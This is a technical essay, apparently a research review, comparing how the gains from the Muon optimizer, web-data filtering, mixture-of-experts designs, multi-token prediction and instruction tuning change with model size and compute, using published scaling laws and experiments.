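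A weak AdamW baseline could explain the difference. Mehta and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to match the size of AdamW's so that both could use the same settings, and they do not describe a separate search for AdamW's best settings. One of their tests also suggests that the baseline was weak. When they removed Muon's defining feature, the step that equalises the singular values, the remaining optimizer reached the target in 22,000 steps, compared with 17,000 for the full Muon and 33,000 for AdamW. That result is hard to reconcile with the advantage of AdamW over SGD that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

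The largest runs come from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, eight billion of them used for each token, on one trillion tokens. This took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 35 times as much as the largest run in the 2025 comparison of optimizers. Muon finished with a lower loss than AdamW, although Wen and colleagues had predicted that it would do slightly worse in a model using about as many parameters per token. The Muon model averaged 63.5 on coding tests, compared with 59.0 for the AdamW model, but scored lower on mathematics, at 80.8 compared with 84.0.

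Muon also had twice AdamW's batch size in this comparison, which makes the result harder to interpret. A larger batch means fewer updates for the same amount of text, so the model often learns less from each token, yet Muon still did better. On the other hand, AdamW already used a batch of 25 million tokens, about 50 times the best size that Wen and colleagues found for one of their small AdamW models. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW gets worse at very large batch sizes while Muon tolerates them, so their setting favours Muon. They also increased the batch size gradually at the start of the larger-batch runs, which may have helped Muon.

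They do not convert the difference in loss into a compute gain. Such a figure would leave out the practical value of larger batches, which let a developer use more chips at once and finish training sooner.

Batch size can also change how optimizers rank in small models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested models with 124 million to 720 million parameters and found that two variants of AdamW did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues got a different ranking, and they attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

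### A lead that disappears after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. This can make the model forget some of what it learned in pre-training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared the Muon and AdamW optimizers before and after fine-tuning. They pre-trained nearly 600 models with 30 million to 600 million parameters and carried out about 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

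Before fine-tuning, Muon had the lower loss at every amount of data, but at 40 tokens per parameter its lead shrank as models grew. After fine-tuning, Muon gave better combinations of loss on the new task and loss on general text when pre-training had used little data, and AdamW did when it had used a lot. When the new task was a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest.

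Li and colleagues conclude that AdamW overtakes Muon at progressively smaller data budgets as models grow. The crossover falls from 320 tokens per parameter for a 30-million-parameter model to 10 for a 600-million-parameter model, but the total data falls only from 9.6 billion tokens to 6 billion. The compute at the crossover rises from about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ to 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Commercial runs use far more compute than this, so if the pattern holds, AdamW would be the better choice for large models that need fine-tuning.

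The researchers' explanation is that Muon's models become more fragile. For each prediction, they subtracted the average score of the wrong tokens from the score of the correct token, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. A prediction with a higher ratio is more likely to survive a disturbance. Muon's models had a higher ratio than AdamW's after little pre-training, but a lower one after a lot. Adding random noise to the parameters also raised the loss of Muon's models more than that of AdamW's, and the difference grew with the amount of pre-training data. The researchers prove a similar trend for a simple memory model, but the proof covers only one training step and compares Muon with plain gradient descent, not AdamW.

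Muon's shrinking lead before fine-tuning may partly reflect the batch size, which was about one million tokens for every model. At 40 tokens per parameter, the smallest model received only about 1,100 updates, compared with 23,000 for the largest. That is a very large batch for such a small model, and Muon handles large batches better than AdamW. As the models grew, the batch became less excessive and Muon lost this advantage. This does not explain the decline that Wen and colleagues found, because they tuned the batch size.

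Studies of Muon may disagree largely because they changed different things. With ordinary weight decay and careful tuning, Muon's gain shrinks with model size up to 1.2 billion parameters. More data per parameter, very large batches and tighter control of the weights all increase the gain, and developers of large models often use the first two. Researchers did not systematically tune both optimizers in the runs above 1.2 billion parameters, so those runs can't show whether these effects fully offset the decline. Even if they do, a lower loss after pre-training may not lead to a better model after fine-tuning.

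### When filtering stops helping

Much of the training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam, repetition and badly extracted text. Developers usually filter out most of it. Goyal and colleagues argued in 2024 that how strictly to filter depends on the compute budget, and that developers with a lot of compute should filter less aggressively. Their evidence came from models that combine images and text.

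Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and claim that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
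| English text | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and text that a classifier rates as poor | 2.1% |

They then trained models of several sizes on each version, for as long as the loss kept improving or their compute allowed. Models with 15 million parameters trained on the raw text never caught up with those trained on the four looser filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw text eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The raw text went from giving the worst results of all the versions at the lowest compute to giving the best at the highest.

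Part of the reason is that filtering leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it. The first few repetitions are nearly as useful as new text, but earlier research found diminishing returns after about four. For a model with one billion parameters, the raw text overtook RefinedWeb at about these points:

| Raw text (tokens) | Left after filtering | Passes over the raw text | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) |
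|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 87 million | 1 | 670 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 260 million | 3 | 6 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | 1.3 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

In the second row, the unfiltered run goes through its text three times, for a total of 6 billion tokens. A filtered run of the same length would go through its 260 million tokens 23 times. The filtered text is better, but by then the model has little left to learn from it. For these crossovers, the raw text had to beat the lowest loss that the filtered text gave after any length of training, so it may take the lead earlier in a comparison at equal compute.

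The table also shows that the crossover depends on the amount of raw text. With 15 times as much text, it comes at about 150 times the compute. Larger models need fewer passes, which slows this increase, but a developer with more text can still benefit from filtering at larger scales than one with less.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens. They estimated the crossover twice, assuming 600 tokens per parameter in the first estimate and four passes over the raw text in the second. Both estimates were near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the raw text, and the second implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates are very uncertain because the largest sample in the experiments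 had only 10 billion tokens. If they are roughly right, filtering Common Crawl still saves compute in today's largest runs.

### How large models cope with poor text

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest models did worse with raw text however long they trained. To test how well models of different sizes tolerate useless text, the researchers added random strings of letters and new web pages with their words shuffled.

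Both kinds of text harmed the smallest models. In larger models, the harm from random strings mostly disappeared, and the shuffled pages became useful. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as normal ones. Even that model was still improving when the experiment ended. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". A large model can apparently learn from this while keeping track of normal word order separately.

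This works only if the model can recognise the poor text. Nothing precedes the first token of a page, so the model cannot tell at that point whether the page is shuffled, and its predictions of first tokens did not improve. False statements in otherwise normal text would be a greater problem. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from a standard knowledge test and asked a language model to classify them. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. They conclude that harmful text of this kind is rare, though they checked only a few subjects. The pages they searched also date from before 2023, so they contain little AI-written text.

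Another recent study, *TBDFiltering* (2026), trained models of various sizes on 172 billion tokens, either selected by its own filter or sampled at random from the same web collections. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks. This is compatible with a crossover, because both groups had the same amount of text. Filtering has a disadvantage when it leaves so little text that a developer must repeat some of it, which a larger pool would have made unnecessary.

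### How much progress comes from better data

If better data explains most past progress, "algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for it, as Epoch AI notes. The most direct estimate of data's share comes from the experiment mentioned earlier that compared model recipes with training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published model recipe and one public text dataset. They trained combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each level of compute. Because loss is not comparable between datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

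At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, and making the same move for the recipe gave 3.7. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the total on a log scale. But they do not seem to multiply fully. Their product is 44, while the researchers put the combined gain at a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. They still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores.

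The researchers warn that both gains may differ in larger runs. Many changes to model recipes keep large models stable during training or make long texts manageable, and small runs with short texts hardly benefit from them. Large models may also have less need for carefully chosen text, for the reasons Mohri and colleagues give. Both effects would reduce the share of progress that comes from data.

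Newer text collections are also much larger, and this advantage could grow with compute even as the benefit of strict filtering shrinks. The 2019 collection has only about 9 billion tokens. That is enough at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the Chinchilla formula gives an optimum of 7.3 billion. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP the optimum is 370 billion, so a developer limited to the 2019 text would have to repeat it about 41 times.

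## Mixture-of-experts models: does the gain shrink, hold or grow?

Mixture of experts is now a common design for large language models, but the several published scaling laws for it differ on how its gain over an ordinary Transformer changes with model size. In one study the gain shrinks as models get larger, in others it grows, and Gundlach and colleagues treat it as constant.

### How the design saves compute

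In a standard ("dense") Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with sets of parallel networks, called experts, and leaves the attention layers unchanged. At each expert layer, a small router scores every expert by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix. The token goes only to the experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, usually weighted by those scores.

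A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only those that process a given token. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, so adding experts makes the model larger but adds only a little compute, for the router. Ling-mini-beta, which Tian, Chen and colleagues trained for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), has 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion are active. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router picks 12 of 384 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token. Training the model takes about as much compute per token as training a dense model of 0.85 billion parameters.

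An expert also learns only from the tokens that reach it. If the router sends nearly all tokens to a few experts, the others learn little, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use.

### Clark and colleagues: a benefit that fades

The early evidence that the gain shrinks comes from *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind study covered 168 models, with three kinds of router, six base sizes and between 2 and 512 experts. The largest had 200 billion parameters in total. Each token went to one expert in every second feed-forward layer, and every model trained on 130 billion tokens of English text.

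For the best router, the fitted law is

log L = 1.104 − 0.082 × log N − 0.108 × log Ê + 0.009 × log N × log Ê

where L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and Ê the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off at both ends of the range. The logarithms are to base 10. The last term is the important one. It makes the benefit of extra experts proportional to 0.108 − 0.009 × log N, which falls as N grows and reaches zero at about 10¹² parameters. With unrounded coefficients, the researchers put this point at 937 billion, and at only 83 to 85 billion for the other two routers.

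The law also gives the size of the dense model that would match a given mixture-of-experts model. With 64 experts, a model with 100 million active parameters matches a dense model 4.6 times as large, and a model with one billion active parameters matches a dense model 3.1 times as large. The models being compared train on the same text, so these ratios are also the gains in compute, and they imply a p of about 0.83.

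Routing helped at every size that Clark and colleagues tried, so their estimate that the benefit ends at 937 billion parameters is an extrapolation. It also assumes training on only 130 billion tokens, or 0.14 tokens per parameter, which is less than 1 per cent of the usual Chinchilla recommendation. The researchers warn that the estimate depends heavily on the number of tokens and should rise with longer training.

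### Krajewski and colleagues: a benefit that grows

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, changed two things. They varied the length of training, from 16 to 130 billion tokens, and they varied the size of the experts. Their "granularity" G is the width of a normal feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At G = 16, each expert is a sixteenth of the normal size and each token goes to 16 of them, so the number of active parameters doesn't change. They ran over 100 experiments, keeping the experts' combined size at 64 times that of a normal layer, and fitted

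L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

for mixture-of-experts models and

L = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

for dense ones. Here N is the total number of parameters, not the active number. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes it as active, but only the total comes close to reproducing the losses that Krajewski and colleagues list.

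Forethought cites this study for a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The study does claim that, and it also claims a gain of more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Its published coefficients and listed losses give a gain of about 19-fold at 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and about 28-fold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These results support the 20-fold figure but fall short of the 40-fold one, though rounding in the coefficients could explain most of the shortfall.

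Both figures are extrapolations. The models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, but only about 3 million to 86 million active ones, so no mixture-of-experts run can have used much more than 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP implies a dense run of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 30 times that limit. The irreducible loss of 0.47 is another reason for caution, since most fits on web text give between 1.7 and 2.0. Differences in tokenizers and data may explain some of the gap, but if 0.47 is too low, it distorts the exponents used in the extrapolation.

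### Why the result reversed

Krajewski and colleagues blame the reversal on the fixed training length in the DeepMind study. Tian and colleagues agree, and their experiments show why training length could matter. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their best mixture-of-experts model uses about 65 per cent of the compute per token of the best dense model and trains on about 1.5 times as much text. The DeepMind models all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones got fewer tokens per parameter. A base model with 15 million parameters got about 8,700 tokens per parameter, and one with 870 million got about 150. If mixture-of-experts models need long training to show their advantage, that advantage would shrink as the DeepMind models got larger, even if it held steady in runs that properly balanced model size and training length.

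The formula that Krajewski and colleagues published does not support this explanation, plausible as it is. At 130 billion training tokens, the formula's loss from limited data is 0.72 for mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 for dense ones, so the dense model's loss stays higher however large both become. With full-sized experts, the gain under this formula grows from 6.8 at 100 million active parameters to about 10 at one billion, while under the DeepMind law it shrinks from 4.6 to 3.1. The two laws are fairly close only near 100 million. For larger models at this training length, the DeepMind law has more support, because Clark and colleagues tested base models of 370 million and 870 million parameters.

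Expert size explains another part of the difference. By the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, shrinking the experts to a sixteenth of full size (a granularity, G, of 16) roughly doubles the gain at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Smaller experts also suit larger models better, because the router, which must score every expert, takes up a smaller share of a larger model. In a model of width d, the router's parameters amount to about 64 × G / (12 × d) of the other active parameters. At G = 16, that is 17 per cent for a width of 512 but only 2 per cent for a width of 4,096. The best granularity therefore rises with compute, which they calculate as from 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 64 at 5 × 10²⁵, so a study that keeps experts at full size misses this source of growth in the gain.

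### A more careful measurement

Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters, using between about 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They first searched for the best learning rate, batch size and division of compute between model and data, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and then varied one design choice at a time.

The gain depended mainly on the activation ratio A, the share of experts that a token uses. The fewer it used, the larger the gain, down to the lowest ratio they tested, 0.8 per cent. Granularity had an optimum of about 12. Their G is half as large as that of Krajewski and colleagues for the same expert, so this corresponds to about 24 on the other scale. With their fitted values, the law for the gain is

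g = (A + 0.016)^(−s)

s = 0.0761 × log₁₀ C − 1.23 + 0.117 × log₂ G − 0.0167 × (log₂ G)²

The paper does not give the bases of the logarithms, but the bases used here reproduce both its best granularity and its headline figure. For A = 3.1 per cent and G = 12, s is 0.50 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.65 at 10²² FLOP. The gain is therefore 0.047^(−0.50), or about 4.6, at the smaller budget and 7.2 at the larger one. The larger figure matches the sevenfold gain that Forethought cites.

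| Formula | Design | Gain at a smaller budget | Gain at a larger budget | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 64 full-sized experts, 130 billion tokens | 4.6 at 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.1 at 8 × 10²⁰ | 0.83 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 64-fold expansion, best granularity | 19 at 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 28 at 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.03 |
| Tian and colleagues | 3.1% of experts active, granularity 12 | 4.6 at 10²⁰ | 7.2 at 10²² | 1.10 |

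Forethought calls the gain "strongly scale-dependent". With a p of 1.10, the gain quadruples when compute grows a million-fold. That matters a great deal to a developer, but it is far below the 90-fold rise in the early Transformer's gain over the LSTM. Krajewski and colleagues report a much larger gain that grows more slowly. Even their own figures of 20 and 40 imply a p of only about 1.06.

The two later studies report gains that differ by a factor of four at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the other team's models were sparser, using 1/64 of the experts for each token. But putting that ratio and the other team's granularity of 16 into the Ant Group formula raises the gain only from 4.6 to 5.5. Tian and colleagues also point out that the other team used the same training settings in every experiment, which could have hurt the dense models' performance.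 I expect tuning to explain more of the gap than sparsity does, although nobody has tested this.

The best check on the Ant Group formula is a pair of larger models trained on the same trillion tokens. Training the mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, took roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training the dense model, which has 6.1 billion parameters, took about seven times as much. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of standard tests and the dense model averaged 44.0. The paper is inconsistent about whether Ling-mini-beta's final loss was lower than the dense model's or only came within about 0.01 of it. By the Chinchilla formula, a loss 0.01 higher would reduce the gain from about sevenfold to about sixfold.

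The formula predicts a gain of 6.5 for Ling-mini-beta's design at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and 4.9 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the top of the fitted range. The result therefore suggests that the gain kept growing as compute increased by another factor of 17, but it comes from a single pair of models, reported by the team that proposed the formula.

### What a growing gain does to the constant factor of 2

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain, which makes up most of their 2.6-fold scale-independent gain. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their compute level for 2023, the Ant Group formula gives a 7.4-fold gain for a model with 3.1 per cent of its experts active. Using 7.4 in place of 2 would raise their total gain from 3,360-fold to about 12,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers would then account for about 62 per cent of the total, down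 from 72 per cent, and only about 3 per cent would remain independent of scale.

That substitution overstates the gain for 2023, when developers usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. For a model that uses a quarter of its experts, with each expert half the normal size, the formula gives a gain of about 1.8. A factor of 2 is therefore reasonable for designs of that time, but less so for the sparser designs that followed.

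The assumption that the factor stays constant affects the trend more, and is why Gundlach and colleagues find no growth in the gain over dense Transformers. If p is 1.10, that gain grows by about 15 per cent a year at the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute that they assume. They acknowledge that increasing the number of experts with scale might make the gain grow.

### Equal compute, equal parameters or equal hardware

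All these gains are measured in compute alone. Ling-mini-beta needs a seventh of the compute of the dense model it was compared with, but it has 2.9 times as many parameters to store, and an optimizer such as AdamW keeps two extra numbers for each parameter during training. A developer short of memory might prefer to compare models with equal total parameters.

The outcome depends on what the comparison holds equal. The table uses the Chinchilla formula to estimate how various dense models would compare with Ling-mini-beta, assuming that Ling-mini-beta performs exactly as well as the 6.1-billion-parameter model. The formula was fitted to other data, so the differences are rough.

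| Held equal | Dense parameters | Dense training tokens | Dense compute relative to Ling-mini-beta | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and text | 0.85 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | Ling-mini-beta, by 0.18 |
| Loss and text | 6.1 billion | 1 trillion | 7 | neither |
| Total parameters and text | 17.5 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | dense, by 0.06 |
| Total parameters and compute | 17.5 billion | 49 billion | 1 | Ling-mini-beta, by 0.18 |

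A dense model with as many total parameters as a mixture-of-experts model outperforms it when both train on the same text, because the dense model uses 20 times the compute. If the two use equal compute instead, the dense model can train on only a twentieth of the text and does worse. Neither comparison measures the compute gain, because both prevent the dense model from using its compute well.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed mixture-of-experts model can outperform a dense model with the same total parameters and compute. To use the same compute, it has to process more tokens, so it needs more text or must repeat what it has. The paper also criticises comparisons that fix only compute, since a very sparse model can then have nearly 100 times as many parameters as the dense one. According to Tian and colleagues,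 *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise found that mixture-of-experts models can beat dense ones under a limit on memory or total parameters. These models can therefore keep an advantage when memory is taken into account, but a sevenfold gain in FLOP does not mean a sevenfold saving in hardware.

Communication between chips can reduce the saving further. In large runs the experts are on different chips, so each token's data must be sent to its experts and back, and the other chips sit idle until those with the busiest experts finish. Very small experts also add routing work. In one small model that Krajewski and colleagues timed, a granularity of 8 reached a given loss sooner than a granularity of 16, where the experts are smaller and routing took too much of the time.

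*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) criticises earlier scaling laws for ignoring how efficiently a cluster runs each design. It chooses the architecture, the amount of text and the division of work between chips together. If communication between chips takes a larger share of the time in larger clusters, a gain that grows with scale when measured in FLOP could stay flat or shrink when measured in chip-hours.

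Other scaling laws from 2026 do not settle whether the gain shrinks, holds or grows, even when it is measured in FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, which would make the gain nearly constant. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the division of compute between attention and experts should change with both compute and sparsity, while most earlier studies kept it fixed. A fixed division could move away from the optimum as models grow, which would reduce the measured gain. Tian and colleagues found that varying attention's share of compute between 20 and 50 per cent had little effect, but their experiments stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

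### An experiment that could settle it

For a decisive test, researchers would train both kinds of model on the same text over at least a thousandfold range of compute, for example from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP for the mixture-of-experts models. The dense series would have to continue to nearly 10²³ FLOP, so that researchers could measure the dense run that matches the largest mixture-of-experts model instead of extrapolating to it. They would also need to tune each kind separately at several sizes, and train both for at least two lengths relative to model size, to test the explanation for the DeepMind result.

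Over that range, the gain would double if p were 1.10, stay the same if p were 1, and fall by about 30 per cent if p were 0.95. With the scaling exponent Gundlach and colleagues measured, a doubled gain corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.05 at the largest size. That is well above the 0.003 threshold Wen and colleagues used when tuning optimizers, so careful runs should be enough to detect it.

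The researchers would also have to state beforehand whether they will hold compute, total parameters or chip-hours equal, and whether the number and size of the experts will stay fixed or change with scale. Keeping the design fixed measures how one method's gain changes with scale, while choosing the best design at each size measures how much a developer could save. The sec­ond gain could grow even if the gain of every fixed design were constant.

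## Methods that make small models worse and large models better

Neither multi-query nor sparse attention reached a gain above 1 in Foley and colleagues' small experiments. Methods whose gain rises from below 1 to above 1 with scale would be stronger evidence that some improvements need scale.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists techniques that harm small models and help large ones, but its definition also includes techniques that have no effect on small models. In experiments, multi-token prediction, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting have made small models worse. Reinforcement learning may also need a minimum scale, because it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. Developers apply most of these methods to a model that is already trained, so many of the results compare the scores of models of the same size, rather than the training compute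 needed to reach the same performance.

### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, a language model learns to predict the next several tokens instead of only one. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) put several output modules, called heads, on one shared network. At each point in the text, one head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after it, and so on. Training minimises the sum of the heads' losses. After training, a developer can discard the extra heads or use them to draft several tokens at once, which the model then checks. Drafting made a seven-billion-parameter model write code about three times as fast.

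The researchers trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. To keep parameter counts equal, they removed three layers from the shared network of each four-token model. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with one attempt per problem and with 100.

| Parameters | One attempt, next-token | One attempt, four-token | 100 attempts, next-token | 100 attempts, four-token | Extra training time |
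|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 29.9 | 20.1 | 22% |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 13% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 51.0 | 50.1 | 12% |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 7% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 7% |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 9% |

The crossover lies between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters (very roughly 3 × 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP) with one attempt, and between 1.3 and 3 billion parameters with 100 attempts.

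The single-attempt scores also give a rough estimate of the gain. The four-token model with 6.7 billion parameters matched the next-token model with 13 billion, which implies a gain of about 1.8 if both were trained on the same amount of text. The four-token model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as a next-token model with 0.4 billion would have, so its gain was only about 0.6. Both estimates account for the extra training time. They are imprecise because the next-token score more than doubles between 3 and 6.7 billion parameters and then hardly rises.

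### The crossover depends on the task and the data

The advantage on code did not carry over to all kinds of text. When Gloeckle and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on natural language, four-token prediction slightly lowered the average score on standard multiple-choice and question-answering tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, two-token prediction did better than next-token prediction after 200 billion tokens of training but worse after 500 billion.

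In much smaller models, the effect of size was reversed on one task. The researchers trained models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented name that had appeared earlier in the story. Two-token prediction helped greatly in models with up to 30 million parameters but gave no advantage at 100 million. When the training text was better, mostly books, only the two smallest models benefited. The extra prediction task seems to have taught the small models a skill that larger models, or models with better data, learned without it.

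Later experiments did not reproduce the growing advantage of multi-token prediction in larger models. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained models with 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters on educational web pages. Multi-token prediction beat next-token prediction on four of nine standard tests at 1.8 billion parameters, but on only two at 7 billion. After further training on code, its lead on MBPP with 16 attempts was 3.0 percentage points at 1.8 billion parameters and 1.0 at 7 billion. The 2024 study found the opposite trend, although the 2025 models learned mainly from web pages before they saw much code.

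Fine-tuning results also show that a large model is not enough to make multi-token prediction helpful. *AdaMTP* (2026) compares standard multi-token prediction with next-token prediction in fine-tuning three existing models, including Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Multi-token prediction did worse on average with each of them.

### Easier objectives and training curricula

If small models struggle because predicting distant tokens is too hard, an easier task should help them. Zuhri and colleagues tested this with token order prediction, which trains a model to rank the tokens in its vocabulary by how soon each will next appear, rather than to predict the token at an exact position. It beat ordinary training on at least six of nine tests at 340 million parameters and on all nine at 1.8 billion. Small models can therefore benefit from learning about later text, even at a size where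 the 2024 study found that predicting exact later tokens did harm.

In *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025) changed the objective during training. Their "reverse curriculum" starts with four-token prediction and removes one token at a time until only next-token prediction remains. They measured the result in bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

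| Text units | Parameters | Next unit only | Four units throughout | Reverse curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.3 billion | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Tokens | 3 billion | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Bytes | 1.3 billion | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Bytes | 3 billion | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

The curriculum removed about two thirds of the harm with ordinary tokens, and with single bytes it turned a small harm into a small benefit at both sizes. Predicting four bytes is much easier than predicting four tokens, because four bytes often make up no more than one word. Under the curriculum, however, the extra heads have been unused for some time by the end of training and no longer speed up generation much. The models were trained on only about 1.7 billion tokens, far fewer than usual for their size.

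Distillation, in which one set of predictions serves as the training target for another, is a third way to change the recipe. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, uses the model as its own teacher. Let p be an extra head's prediction for a later token, q the prediction that the same model makes for that token once it has read the text just before it, and x the token that actually appears. The standard training signal depends on p − x, which splits into two parts:

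p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part pulls the extra head towards the model's own better-informed prediction. The second part contains that prediction's error and the randomness of the text. As the model improves, the error shrinks but the randomness remains, so the second part becomes mostly noise. Teoh found that this part interferes more with learning as models grow. Removing it from the signal to the extra heads and the shared network improved next-token prediction at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

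Those improvements are relative to standard multi-token prediction, so they do not show that the method now beats next-token training in small models. They also suggest that standard multi-token prediction has a drawback that grows with scale, which could help explain Zuhri and colleagues' results at seven billion parameters.

Many recent large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, use some form of multi-token prediction. Their developers may have adopted it largely for faster generation, as with multi-query attention, so its popularity is weak evidence that it improves training.

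### Instruction tuning

A model trained only to predict text often continues a request instead of answering it. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions, such as "Translate this sentence to French", paired with correct responses. Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), with a model called FLAN. They turned 62 existing datasets into instructions, using ten wordings for each, and grouped the datasets into 12 types of task.

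"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tuned models to follow instructions on seven types of task and tested them on three others: drawing inferences from sentences, answering factual questions and commonsense reasoning. Tuning raised the average score on the unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it for models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The effect therefore changed from harmful to helpful somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

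The researchers suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. It is hard to take this literally for a model with eight billion parameters, because tuning used only about 250 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), whereas the pre-training collection had 2.49 trillion. A more plausible explanation is that the small models adapted too closely to the training tasks and lost some of their more general abilities. In that case, fewer steps, a lower learning rate or more varied tasks might have avoided the harm. The researchers describe a single setting for the number of steps and the learning rate, although the best values usually depend on model size.

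Developers now routinely release instruction-tuned models with fewer than eight billion parameters. This suggests that the crossover has moved, but it doesn't show how far, because an assistant has to follow instructions even if tuning makes it worse at something else. Repeating the FLAN comparison on current small models, with types of task that were not used in tuning, would test this directly.

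Fine-tuning can still harm a model of this size when the data are unsuitable. In the *AdaMTP* experiments, every form of fine-tuning, including ordinary next-token training, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score. The paper attributes the drop to the difference between the fine-tuning data and the model's earlier training data.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

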